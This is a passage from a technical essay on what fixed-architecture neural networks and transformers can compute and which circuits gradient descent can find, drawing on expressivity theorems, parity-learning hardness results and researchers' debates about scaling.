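Thane Ruthenis pressed Cannell on the same issue in 2023. Ruthenis accepts much of Cannell's picture of the brain, including that it learns most of its algorithms from scratch by a fairly simple procedure. But Ruthenis argues that different combinations of architecture, scale and data lead a learner to different algorithms, and that only some combinations lead to a general one. A fully connected network wouldn't match a language model at any realistic size. As an extreme case, Ruthenis points out that more computing power would not help an architecture that threw away its input, used 10²⁵ operations to generate random numbers and output one of them.

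Cannell doesn't deny this, but he claims that suitable architectures are easy to find and that researchers have known most of what matters for decades. He says a mouse's brain has all the core components of a human one, only smaller. The big-brained animals he cites reached high intelligence separately, and even octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved very differently, arrived at similar algorithms. On his account, people pulled ahead of other animals because language let each generation learn from all the previous ones, and a person raised by animals would just be a smart animal.

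Ruthenis asked whether somebody who learns to add just memorises more sums than an animal can. Cannell said that most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a short step-by-step procedure for longer numbers. So both think that a good learner acquires procedures that work on cases it has never seen. They differ over whether existing designs can acquire the most general procedures. Ruthenis expects a missing piece of architecture to bring a sudden jump in ability, while Cannell expects the remaining fixes, such as better recurrence, to mostly improve efficiency.

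Another participant brought up a 2013 paper in which Han and colleagues reported that mice with grafts of human glial cells, which support and regulate neurons, had more adaptable synapses and did better on several learning tasks. Cannell said he wouldn't have predicted this. He suspected that the improvement came from faster learning that used more energy. That may be right, but it would mean that something besides size affects how well a brain learns.

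I think Cannell's argument from separate lineages is his best, because it directly addresses Lin's worry. If evolution found workable designs several times, they can't be very rare among the brains evolution could build. They may not be as common among the networks that engineers can train by gradient descent.

### Can local search invent a wheel?

Gradient descent's small steps make it a local search. Lucius Bushnaq encountered this problem after a small talk at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He had proposed, with what he admitted was a lot of hand-waving, that training a network is a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction. Suppose we pick a 100-bit program at random. A program that needs only 60 bits leaves 40 free, so it has 2⁴⁰ versions. One that needs 80 bits has 2²⁰ versions, about a millionth as many. Bushnaq suggested that simple functions likewise take up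 far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones.

Two colleagues, Kaarel and Dmitry, thought that this left out the search. Kaarel's example was the wheel. People can think of this simple idea, but evolution, which is a local search like gradient descent, has hardly ever produced one. He expected gradient descent to fail in the same way with most mathematical concepts, "at any scale that fits in this universe". He argued that people arrive at a new concept by working out what it has to do and looking for something that does it, rather than by making small changes to an old concept and keeping whatever works slightly better. He also cited parity, where networks struggle to find which input bits count, although anyone who thinks of writing the examples as linear equations can solve for them.

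Bushnaq replied that small steps from one second to the next can add up to large ones over a longer period. Someone who wants to build a car might first imagine one whose wheels turn without an engine, get that to work, and then return to the original problem from a new starting point, rather than mentally trying out random cars. The rules for choosing what to think about next could come from ordinary learning. They would be crude at first, perhaps only a memory of what helped last time, and could eventually become as sophisticated as formal logic. He doubts that any single insight unites these rules, or that general intelligence needs the most sophisticated ones.

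Kaarel had already allowed for part of this. He said a system produced by gradient descent might invent concepts by thinking, just as evolution never built a cart but did produce an animal that could. He thought this could require a training setup beyond those common today. So they agree that a local search can produce a thinker, but disagree about how much this would take beyond today's methods.

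Dmitry objected that even if a function takes up a large share of the space of weights, gradient descent can reach it only by a path from a typical starting point, and each stage of the path has to improve on the one before. Training therefore favours the most efficient small change to the current solution, which may lead to a solution quite different from the most efficient one overall. Dmitry thinks that networks can't learn the solution an ideal learner would prefer in any interesting real case, and that they often end up with a more modular one. He doesn't conclude that such problems are hopeless, since a network that had already learned some language and logic could solve parity by a roundabout route. Bushnaq accepted the objection and called his slides a simplified first story.

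Cannell's defence of very wide networks addresses only part of this problem. Improving many variants of a circuit at once helps if some of them start with a slight advantage. But if no partial version lowers the error, training can't improve any of them gradually, and the network would have to be wide enough to contain a nearly finished copy by luck.

### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about definitions or priors, and no experiment will settle it. The rest turns on questions that theory or experiment can address:

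1. What can a network of fixed architecture compute in one pass, and how much does writing out intermediate steps add? If chain of thought gives a network the full use of programs, Skalse's contrast with circuits loses most of its force.
2. Which functions with small circuits does gradient descent fail to find, and do practical data contain many of them? Sutskever thinks such cases are mostly artificial. Kaarel thinks they include most of mathematics.
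3. When a general rule and a set of special cases both fit the data, which does training settle on, and how many examples does it take to reach the rule?
4. Do trained networks contain general algorithms, as Furman believes, or the huge collections of rules of thumb that Skalse suspects?
5. How much extra scale would a weaker architecture need to match a better one? Cannell expects most improvements in design to act like multipliers on efficiency, whereas Ruthenis expects at least one to open up abilities that scale alone wouldn't reach.
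6. Does a learner that searches a narrower set of program-like hypotheses generalise better from a few examples, and can it still cope with messy data such as photographs and ordinary text?

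## What a network of fixed architecture can compute

The scaling argument rests on the premise that a large enough network contains every circuit intelligence needs. Whether this is true depends on how large the network may be, how long its inputs are, and whether it has to answer in a single pass.

### Universal approximation and its price

The best-known support for the premise is the universal approximation theorem, which Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, credit to a 1989 paper by Hornik and colleagues. Take any continuous function f on a bounded region of inputs, and any error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network g, with a single layer of units between its input and its output, such that

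|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem puts no limit on how many units the layer has.

The lecture notes *Neural nets* show how a network can compute any function on n bits. They write each bit as −1 or +1 and give every input pattern its own hidden unit. The unit for pattern z multiplies the input by z position by position and adds up the products. The sum is n if the input matches z exactly and at most n − 2 if it doesn't, so a threshold of n − 1 makes the unit respond only to z. The output unit turns on if any hidden unit whose pattern should get the answer 1 is on. This network is Skalse's lookup table built out of units, and it can take 2ⁿ hidden units, which is about a million for 20 bits and 10³⁰ for 100.

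A cleverer construction can do much better for some functions, but for most there is nothing much cleverer to find. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed this in 1949 by counting circuits. Suppose a circuit has s gates with two inputs each. Each gate computes one of 16 functions and takes each of its inputs from an input bit or another gate, so there are at most 16(s + n)² ways to set up a gate and (16(s + n)²)^s ways to set up the circuit. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what the circuit computes, so we can divide by s!. When s is much larger than n, this leaves roughly (cs)^s different functions, for some constant c. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions on n bits, so covering them all requires

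s log₂(cs) ≥ 2ⁿ, which gives s ≈ 2ⁿ/n.

For 20 bits that is about 52,000 gates, and for 100 bits about 10²⁸. Much smaller circuits can compute only a tiny share of the functions, so almost every function needs about this many gates.

The same argument applies to weights. A network with W weights of b bits each has 2^(Wb) settings, so it can't compute more than that many functions. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits. Covering every function of 42 input bits would take 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion, bits. So no network with that many 16-bit weights can express every function of 42 bits, which is about five characters of text, whatever its architecture.

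This does little damage to the scaling argument, which concerns only computations that take a feasible number of steps.

### From running time to network size

A much better theorem covers those computations. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that a network with O(T(n)²) units, meaning at most a constant times T(n)², can express any predictor that a computer can run in time T(n) on n inputs. The proof is easiest to picture with a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape of cells, and at each step it reads a cell, writes to it and moves at most one cell, so in T steps it can visit only about T cells. The computation can be drawn as a grid with a row for each step and a column for each cell. The contents of each square depend only on the three nearest squares in the row above, so a small group of units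 can compute them. A grid of T rows and T columns of such groups carries out the whole computation. A program that runs for 1,000 steps needs about a million groups, in about 1,000 layers. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) proves a similar result for networks whose units square their inputs, with slightly more layers.

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) gives a more readable translation. It defines a small programming language with variables, addition, comparisons and loops, and shows how to compile programs in that language into networks. One program tests whether a number is prime by multiplying every pair of smaller numbers from 2 upwards and checking whether any product equals the number. For each limit N, there is a network that agrees with the program on every number up to N. The network is large but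 repetitive, so a compressed description of it is short. The program stays the same as N grows, but a higher limit requires another network, because a network that answers in one pass needs separate wiring for each turn of a loop.

Unlike a lookup table, a learner restricted to such computations also doesn't need exponentially many examples. In a 2015 lecture, Shalev-Shwartz pointed out that the functions computable in T steps all belong to a class of networks that needs only O(T²) examples for a given accuracy. A learner that could pick any network in that class that fit the data would need no other inductive bias to do well on new examples of the same kind. This supports Cannell's claim that a general learner needs only a little prior information, but it doesn't show how long the learner would take to find a network that fits.

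### The circuit is already in there

The most literal form of the premise concerns untrained networks. In 2018 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that, if trained alone, would perform as well as the full trained network. In the strong version, pruning the random network (deleting some of its connections) is enough to produce a subnetwork that performs well without any training.

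Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any target network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that closely approximates it. The subnetwork gives nearly the same output as the target on every input in a bounded region. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, calculated that this proof required the random network to be wider than the target by a factor of about d⁴l², where d is the target's width and l its depth. They reduced the factor to about log(dl). For a target 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, ignoring constants, the factor falls from 10 billion to about 10. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a logarithmic bound on the number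 of units per target weight.

The improvement comes from adding random numbers together instead of choosing one. Suppose we want to match a target weight of 0.3 to within 0.001, using random numbers between −1 and 1. Only one number in a thousand is close enough, so we would need about a thousand of them to have a good chance. But 20 random numbers have about a million subsets, and typically hundreds of those have sums close enough to 0.3. The random network supplies the numbers through parallel connections, and pruning keeps a subset whose sum is close enough. This takes two layers for each layer of the target, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

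*On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) states the result in terms of weights. A random network with m weights contains an approximation, to within ε, of any target with up to about m/log₂(1/ε) weights. For an error of 0.001, the random network needs about ten times as many weights as the target, again ignoring constants. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025), Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues extended the theorem to transformers without normalisation layers. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as they widened the random network.

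These theorems bear on the worry that a very wide network would help gradient descent only if it happened to contain a nearly finished copy of the right circuit. A moderately wider network does contain such a copy, which deleting the right connections would expose. Until those connections are deleted, they obscure the circuit's output. The random weights carry no information about the task, so all of that information must come from choosing which connections to delete, and a network with m weights offers 2^m choices.

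Finding the right subnetwork is hard in general. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method that always found the best subnetwork would also find the best small two-layer network for any data, which computer scientists have strong reasons to think is impossible. That is a worst case, and ordinary data may be easier. Ramanujan and colleagues, whose experiments prompted the strong hypothesis, pruned an image network with random weights until it was as accurate as a somewhat smaller trained one. The theorems therefore replace the problem of choosing weights with the problem of choosing what to delete, which is about as hard.

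### Parity from threshold units

The parity function shows how much a structured function can save. Half of all inputs have an odd number of 1s, so the construction with one unit per pattern needs 2^(n−1) hidden units to compute parity. Units that count can do it with n. For three bits, let each of three hidden units add up all the inputs, and let them turn on when the sum is at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. The output is the first unit, minus the second, plus the third:

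| Number of 1s in the input | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | First − second + third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With more bits, the pattern of plus and minus signs continues. Parity on 100 bits takes 100 hidden units and about 10,000 weights, whereas the lookup table would need 6 × 10²⁹ units.

Adding layers can also reduce the number of gates needed. Two-input XOR gates can compute the parity of 100 bits in seven layers with 99 gates, by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. But Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the 1980s that parity needs many more gates when the number of layers is fixed and the gates are AND, OR and NOT, which can't count how many of their inputs are 1. For n bits, no fixed power of n is enough gates, even when each gate can take any number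 of inputs.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate can have any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into an "at least k" gate, which lets TC⁰ circuits compute parity, a function AC⁰ circuits can't compute.

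Transformers have a fixed number of layers too. In each layer, attention gives every position in the text an average of information from other positions, weighted by how well their contents match a query computed at that position. A small network then processes each position separately. Circuits with majority gates can compute such averages in a fixed number of layers. A single pass through a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

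That result assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. Numbering a million positions, for example, takes 20 bits. With a constant number of bits, the class shrinks to AC⁰, partly because an even average over a long enough text gives each position a weight that rounds to zero. Unlimited precision would let a transformer do more, but most researchers consider it unrealistic. Real models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the theorems describe how they should behave as inputs grow, but not exactly where they will fail.

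*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that transformers are universal approximators as well as being subject to the TC⁰ limit. These results are compatible because the approximation theorem allows a larger network to be used for a given input length, while the TC⁰ theorem is about what a fixed network can compute as its input grows.

One problem that may be out of reach is graph connectivity, such as deciding from a list of roads whether there is a route from A to B. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls it a common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't do this. Another candidate is reading a long list of rearrangements of five cups and deciding whether every cup ends up where it started. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list this as an open question.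 The limits on what transformers can do in one pass therefore depend on conjectures, though most experts believe them.

A particular transformer may be unable to solve a problem even if the problem is in TC⁰. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity. Their proof counts how many input bits would change the answer if flipped. For parity this is always all n bits, but for a one-layer transformer the average can't grow much faster than √n. Two layers are enough if the transformer has some features that real ones lack, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer version that avoids most of these features.

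### More layers, or written steps

One way around the limits of a fixed number of layers is to add layers as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can solve graph connectivity and simulate any finite-state machine by repeating the same block of layers about log n times, where n is the length of the input. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input one symbol at a time. In the cups example, 1,024 rearrangements can be merged in pairs to leave 512, then 256, and so on, which takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

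Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to simulate any finite-state machine on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and to decide whether two points are connected in a graph of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, these limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Each doubling of the input requires about four more layers for the machines and two for the graphs. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are right, making the network wider is a poor substitute for adding layers, because at fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input size. When they trained transformers on hard finite-state problems, the depth needed closely matched the theory.

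The other remedy is chain of thought. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes costs another pass through the network, and every later pass can read it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine. At each step the transformer writes down which symbol the machine put on its tape and which way the head moved. To find out what is under the head now, it adds up all the moves so far, looks back for the last time the head was in the same place, and copies the symbol from that step. In this way t written steps can simulate t steps of the machine. Putting the results together gives the following picture:

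| What grows with the input length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one pass, fixed layers) | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n layers | Any finite-state machine, and graph connectivity |
| About n written steps | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly the problems in P |

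All of these results assume logarithmic precision, and with chain of thought the precision has to grow with the number of written steps as well as the length of the input. The constructions that simulate a Turing machine also assume an idealised attention that averages only the best-matching positions, and a slightly more flexible form of the usual normalisation. With a constant number of bits, log n written steps leave the transformer in AC⁰, but a longer chain helps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that, at finite precision, chain of thought lets a fixed-depth transformer solve inherently serial problems.

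This answers Skalse's contrast between circuits and programs as far as expressivity goes. With enough written steps, one fixed set of weights can run a program with loops and variables on inputs of any length. Since a universal computer is itself a Turing machine, one set of weights could run any program supplied in the prompt. The network would then contain the program only in the sense that a laptop contains any program it can run, and someone would still have to write the program.

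The number of steps can also be a problem. A program that runs for a million steps needs a million passes through the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical.

Architecture can make an exponential difference to the size a network needs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a family of look-up tasks that get harder as a number m grows. One ordinary attention head of width proportional to m can solve them. If attention can only average all positions equally, a transformer with D layers and p-bit numbers needs a width of at least about 2^m/(D(p + m)). With 32 layers, 16-bit numbers and m = 30, that is about 730,000, ignoring constants. An old architecture can usually simulate a new one, as Sutskever said, but the simulation may be far too big to build.

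### How well the theories predict real transformers

Altabaa and colleagues also tested how well seven theories, including TC⁰, predict which tasks are easy for transformers. They chose 19 tasks, among them parity, majority, binary addition, matching brackets, looking up an item in a list, and graph connectivity. First they trained small four-layer transformers on each task and tested them on new inputs of the same length, up to 256. Then they trained transformers on inputs of length 32 or less and tested them at up to eight times that length, trying 27 combinations of model size and method of marking positions. Finally, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, which had to answer without written reasoning. Some tasks were unsuitable for some of the experiments.

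The most accurate theory in all three experiments was based on C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs can move information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet some condition. Under this theory, a task is easy if a C-RASP program can solve it.

| Experiment | Tasks | TC⁰ correct | C-RASP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the same length | 19 | 10 | 16 |
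| Longer inputs than in training | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Pretrained models, no written reasoning | 17 | 4 | 12 |

TC⁰ predicted poorly because it ruled out only the two versions of graph connectivity. The models failed both in every experiment, so all of its wrong predictions were about tasks that it allowed but the models couldn't do. TC⁰ is only an upper limit, so calling a task easy on that basis just means that the theorem doesn't rule it out. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. Even C-RASP was wrong about a simple task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copying what came next, because real attention can do that efficiently but counting alone can't.

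The small transformers' failure at connectivity matches the TC⁰ prediction but doesn't confirm the explanation behind it, because they failed on graphs with only eight points and the TC⁰ argument is about what happens as graphs grow. When the researchers allowed written reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at lengths up to 128, which fits the theorems about chain of thought.

Several failures had more to do with training than with expressivity. The small transformers couldn't learn to determine whether two points in a graph were directly connected until the researchers gave them feedback on every connection, not just the final answer. On binary addition, they improved with more data, but their accuracy varied widely with the random starting weights. On eight-bit parity, which has only 256 possible inputs, they got between 50% and 59% of their training examples right, although eight threshold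 units are enough to compute it.

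## Which circuits gradient descent can find

The small transformers that failed on eight-bit parity had ample room for a circuit that computes it. Parity has become the standard example of the gap between what a network can compute and what gradient descent can find, because its circuits are small and an old algebraic method learns it easily, while gradient descent often can't learn it at all. Researchers usually study a version with a hidden subset of the n input bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1, and the learner has to find the rule from random inputs and their labels.

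With n = 40 there are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹². A network with 40 hidden threshold units can compute the parity of any of these subsets, so expressivity isn't the obstacle. A shortage of data isn't the obstacle either, because each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 50 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets left is 2⁴⁰/2⁵⁰, or about 0.001.

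Finding the right subset doesn't require trying them all. Take three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for chosen bits and 0 for the others. The examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0,

in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, solves the 40-bit problem from little more than 40 examples in a fraction of a second.

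### Why the gradient hardly depends on the answer

Parities of two different subsets of the bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. Some bit is in only one of the subsets, so flipping it changes one parity but not the other. If each input is paired with the one that differs only in that bit, the parities agree on exactly one input in each pair. A network that computes the parity of 19 of the 20 chosen bits is therefore right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

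Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this lack of partial credit into a bound on the gradient. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let h be the true parity and f_w the function the network computes. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w_j is the average over inputs x of

(f_w(x) − h(x)) · g_j(x),

where g_j(x) is the rate at which the output changes as w_j changes. The true rule enters only through the average of h(x)g_j(x), which is the correlation between h and g_j.

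The 2ⁿ parities are all uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of g_j's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of g_j². This means that g_j can correlate well with a few parities but not with many. If any parity is equally likely to be the true one, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer has an average squared size of at most

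G² / 2ⁿ,

where G² adds up the averages of g_j² over all the weights.

For n = 40, 1/2ⁿ is about 10⁻¹². Its square root is about one millionth, so changing the true subset typically changes the gradient by only about a millionth of G. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Detecting such a small change would therefore take about 10¹² examples per step, which is about the number of possible inputs.

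The derivation makes no assumption about the architecture. A bigger network can have a larger G, but the rest of its gradient and the sampling error grow too. The bound applies at any given setting of the weights, and Shamir's 2016 theorem extends it to a whole training run. Training needs exponentially many steps if the computed gradient may contain even an error far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

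Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network with one hidden layer more than enough units to compute any parity of its inputs. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports the same failure at around 30 bits.

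The problem extends beyond functions of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound for periodic functions, such as the sine of a weighted sum with unknown weights. But the argument applies only when there are many uncorrelated candidates. If we know in advance that the rule is the parity of all the bits, there is only one candidate, and a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

### Short parities and hidden progress

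The bound is much less severe when the learner has to find only a few chosen bits, because there are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training could find such a subset, using fresh random examples at every step. They tried every combination of 10, 20 or 30 input bits; 2, 3 or 4 chosen bits; 15 network designs; and batches ranging from 1 to 1,024 examples. For each combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps with at least one of the step sizes tried. Transformers also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16.

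The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), meaning n raised to some constant multiple of k, where k is the number of chosen bits. The networks had no built-in information that k was small. The exponent increased on larger problems, so the experiments don't show that this rate holds for still larger ones.

In most runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but Barak and colleagues found good evidence that the network was not finding the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they saw different examples.

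Barak and colleagues attribute the progress to a small difference in the gradient. The gradient for the weight from bit i to a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the label multiplied by bit i and whether that unit is on. When bits are written as +1 and −1, multiplying the label by a chosen bit cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by any other bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The unit correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so the weights from the chosen bits receive slightly larger corrections. Repeated steps amplify the difference until the network can use those bits together. In an idealised network that they could analyse fully, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training.

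When k, the number of chosen bits, is small, the gradient contains a usable signal long before the error visibly falls. This partly answers the worry that gradient descent can't build a circuit whose unfinished versions are useless. But 10 bits can be chosen from 1,000 in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, and a method that needs about that many steps is hopeless, even though about 80 examples contain enough information to identify the right subset.

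### What the hardness results assume

The bound for gradients is part of a wider theory of statistical queries. A statistical-query learner has no access to individual examples. Each query returns an average over the data, such as how often the third bit matches the label, with a small error. A noisy gradient averaged over many examples is an answer of this kind. Such a learner needs on the order of nᵏ queries to find the parity of k bits out of n, as Barak and colleagues note. The theorem relies on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that work from noisy averages, so it doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which uses exact individual examples.

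The method stops working, however, if some labels are wrong. If 10% of them are wrong and the method adds 20 equations to isolate one unknown, the result is correct only 50.6% of the time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for learning parity with such noise, and many researchers assume that none exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still relies on that assumption, and several cryptographic schemes depend on a version of it for sparse parities.

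*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) starts from a related cryptographic problem, learning with errors, whose equations use arithmetic modulo a larger number and contain small random errors. If solving this problem takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time method can learn every decision tree with N leaves on N input bits. Results like these cover every efficient learner, including program-search systems and people, so they can't show that neural networks are worse than the alternatives.

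Other theorems show that finding the best possible weights for given data is NP-hard in general. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would prove P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can be NP-hard even for a single layer of simplified attention. NP-hardness again describes only the worst case, and a network can often do well without the best weights.

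The last kind of result assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. It claimed that for n variables the running time must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some constant ε above zero. The new algorithms take time

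2^O(n log log n / √log n),

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. This has very different effects on the four kinds of result:

| Result about learning | What it assumes | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learners that use noisy averages can't efficiently find a hidden parity | Nothing unproved | Unaffected |
| No learner can efficiently handle noisy parity or all decision trees of moderate size | Cryptographic assumptions | Unaffected, but still conditional |
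| No efficient method always finds the best weights | P ≠ NP | Unaffected, but still conditional |
| Some lower bounds on the time needed to fit a two-layer network to within a chosen error | A stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |

The result in the last row comes from *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), which gives lower bounds on the time it takes to fit a two-layer network of ReLUs. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Some of the bounds rely on Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that even distinguishing satisfiable lists of conditions from lists that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time. A fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would also refute Gap-ETH. Other bounds rely on a separate hypothesis about finding densely connected groups of points in a graph, so they could hold even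 if Gap-ETH is false.

Slightly weaker versions of the lost bounds may be recoverable. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms are slower than that for large n, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds follow from it with slightly smaller exponents, and they recover a hardness result of the kind Gap-ETH supplied.

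Training has not become easier in practice either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The refutation is mainly a warning against relying on conjectures. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) takes it as a reason to look for bounds that do not depend on unproven hypotheses, and the gradient bound for parity is one of these.

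### Two networks that can learn anything learnable

Training on one example at a time can avoid that bound, which concerns averaged gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved that whenever an efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions, one can build a polynomial-size network that learns it equally well, up to a vanishing loss of accuracy, when trained by gradient descent on single examples. Parity on any number of bits is one such family. The result holds even with moderate noise in the gradients.

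The construction turns the network into a computer that uses some of its own weights as memory. Abbe and Sandon translate the chosen learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, into a circuit of units. The units' activation function has flat stretches where the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the circuit's wiring. Each memory weight stores one bit in its sign. Before each update, the circuit opens or closes paths from these weights to the output. If the network then gets the example wrong, the gradient step reverses the signs of the memory weights on the open paths, which stores the data the algorithm needs for later steps.

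The starting weights contain the whole algorithm for learning parities, though they don't depend on which parity is the true one. Someone could instead install a program that searches through all short learning algorithms, but they would have to write that into the network too. The theorem shows that the claim "gradient descent can't learn parity" is false unless it restricts the starting weights or the gradients. It doesn't show that a network with ordinary random weights would discover elimination.

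Abbe and Sandon also proved that their positive result fails for large batches. If m is the number of examples in a batch and σ is the amount of noise in the gradient, the network's error rate is at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For hidden parities, C is 2⁻ⁿ, so the error stays near one half if the batches are large enough. With m = 1, the last factor is about 1, so the bound usually rules nothing out.

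*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to supply the learning algorithm. Its network applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid and in every layer, which resembles the construction that turns a Turing machine into a network. A few shared weights can therefore specify a complete program, even if the grid has trillions of units.

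Training starts with random shared weights. Gradient descent then copies the training examples into the first layer, one per row, and the grid runs whatever program the shared weights specify on those examples. Most random programs are useless, so the procedure restarts many times and keeps the network that does best on separate test examples. The number of restarts depends on the program's length but not on the number of input bits. For any fixed program length, the procedure takes polynomial time and does essentially as well as the best learning algorithm of that length, including elimination.

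The shared weights have a learning rate of zero, so gradient descent stores the data but never improves the program, which is found only through random restarts. Goel and colleagues note that one could get a similar guarantee by listing and testing every short program, and they suspect exhaustive search may be unavoidable for some algorithmic problems. The number of restarts grows faster than exponentially with the program's length, and they say the constants are far too large for practical use.

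This result only partly supports the scaling argument. A neural network can discover a learning algorithm that its designers left out, but it does so because the architecture restricts the search to short programs. A learning program may take up a few kilobytes, while a large network's weights take up terabytes, and the proof depends on searching the smaller space of short programs.

Other proofs show that gradient descent can learn particular functions. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer whose attention depends only on positions can recover a family of target functions that average the inputs at certain positions and then apply a simple layer. After T steps, the excess error is proportional to 1/T. The proof assumes unlimited random data, and the architecture closely matches the targets, but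 training does find the unknown positions and weights.

Suppose the target is the average of ten inputs at unknown positions. Each input correlates with the answer on its own, so gradient descent can find them one by one. If the target is instead the parity of ten random bits, even nine of them together give no information about the answer, so gradient descent can't find them this way.

### Sensitivity and globality

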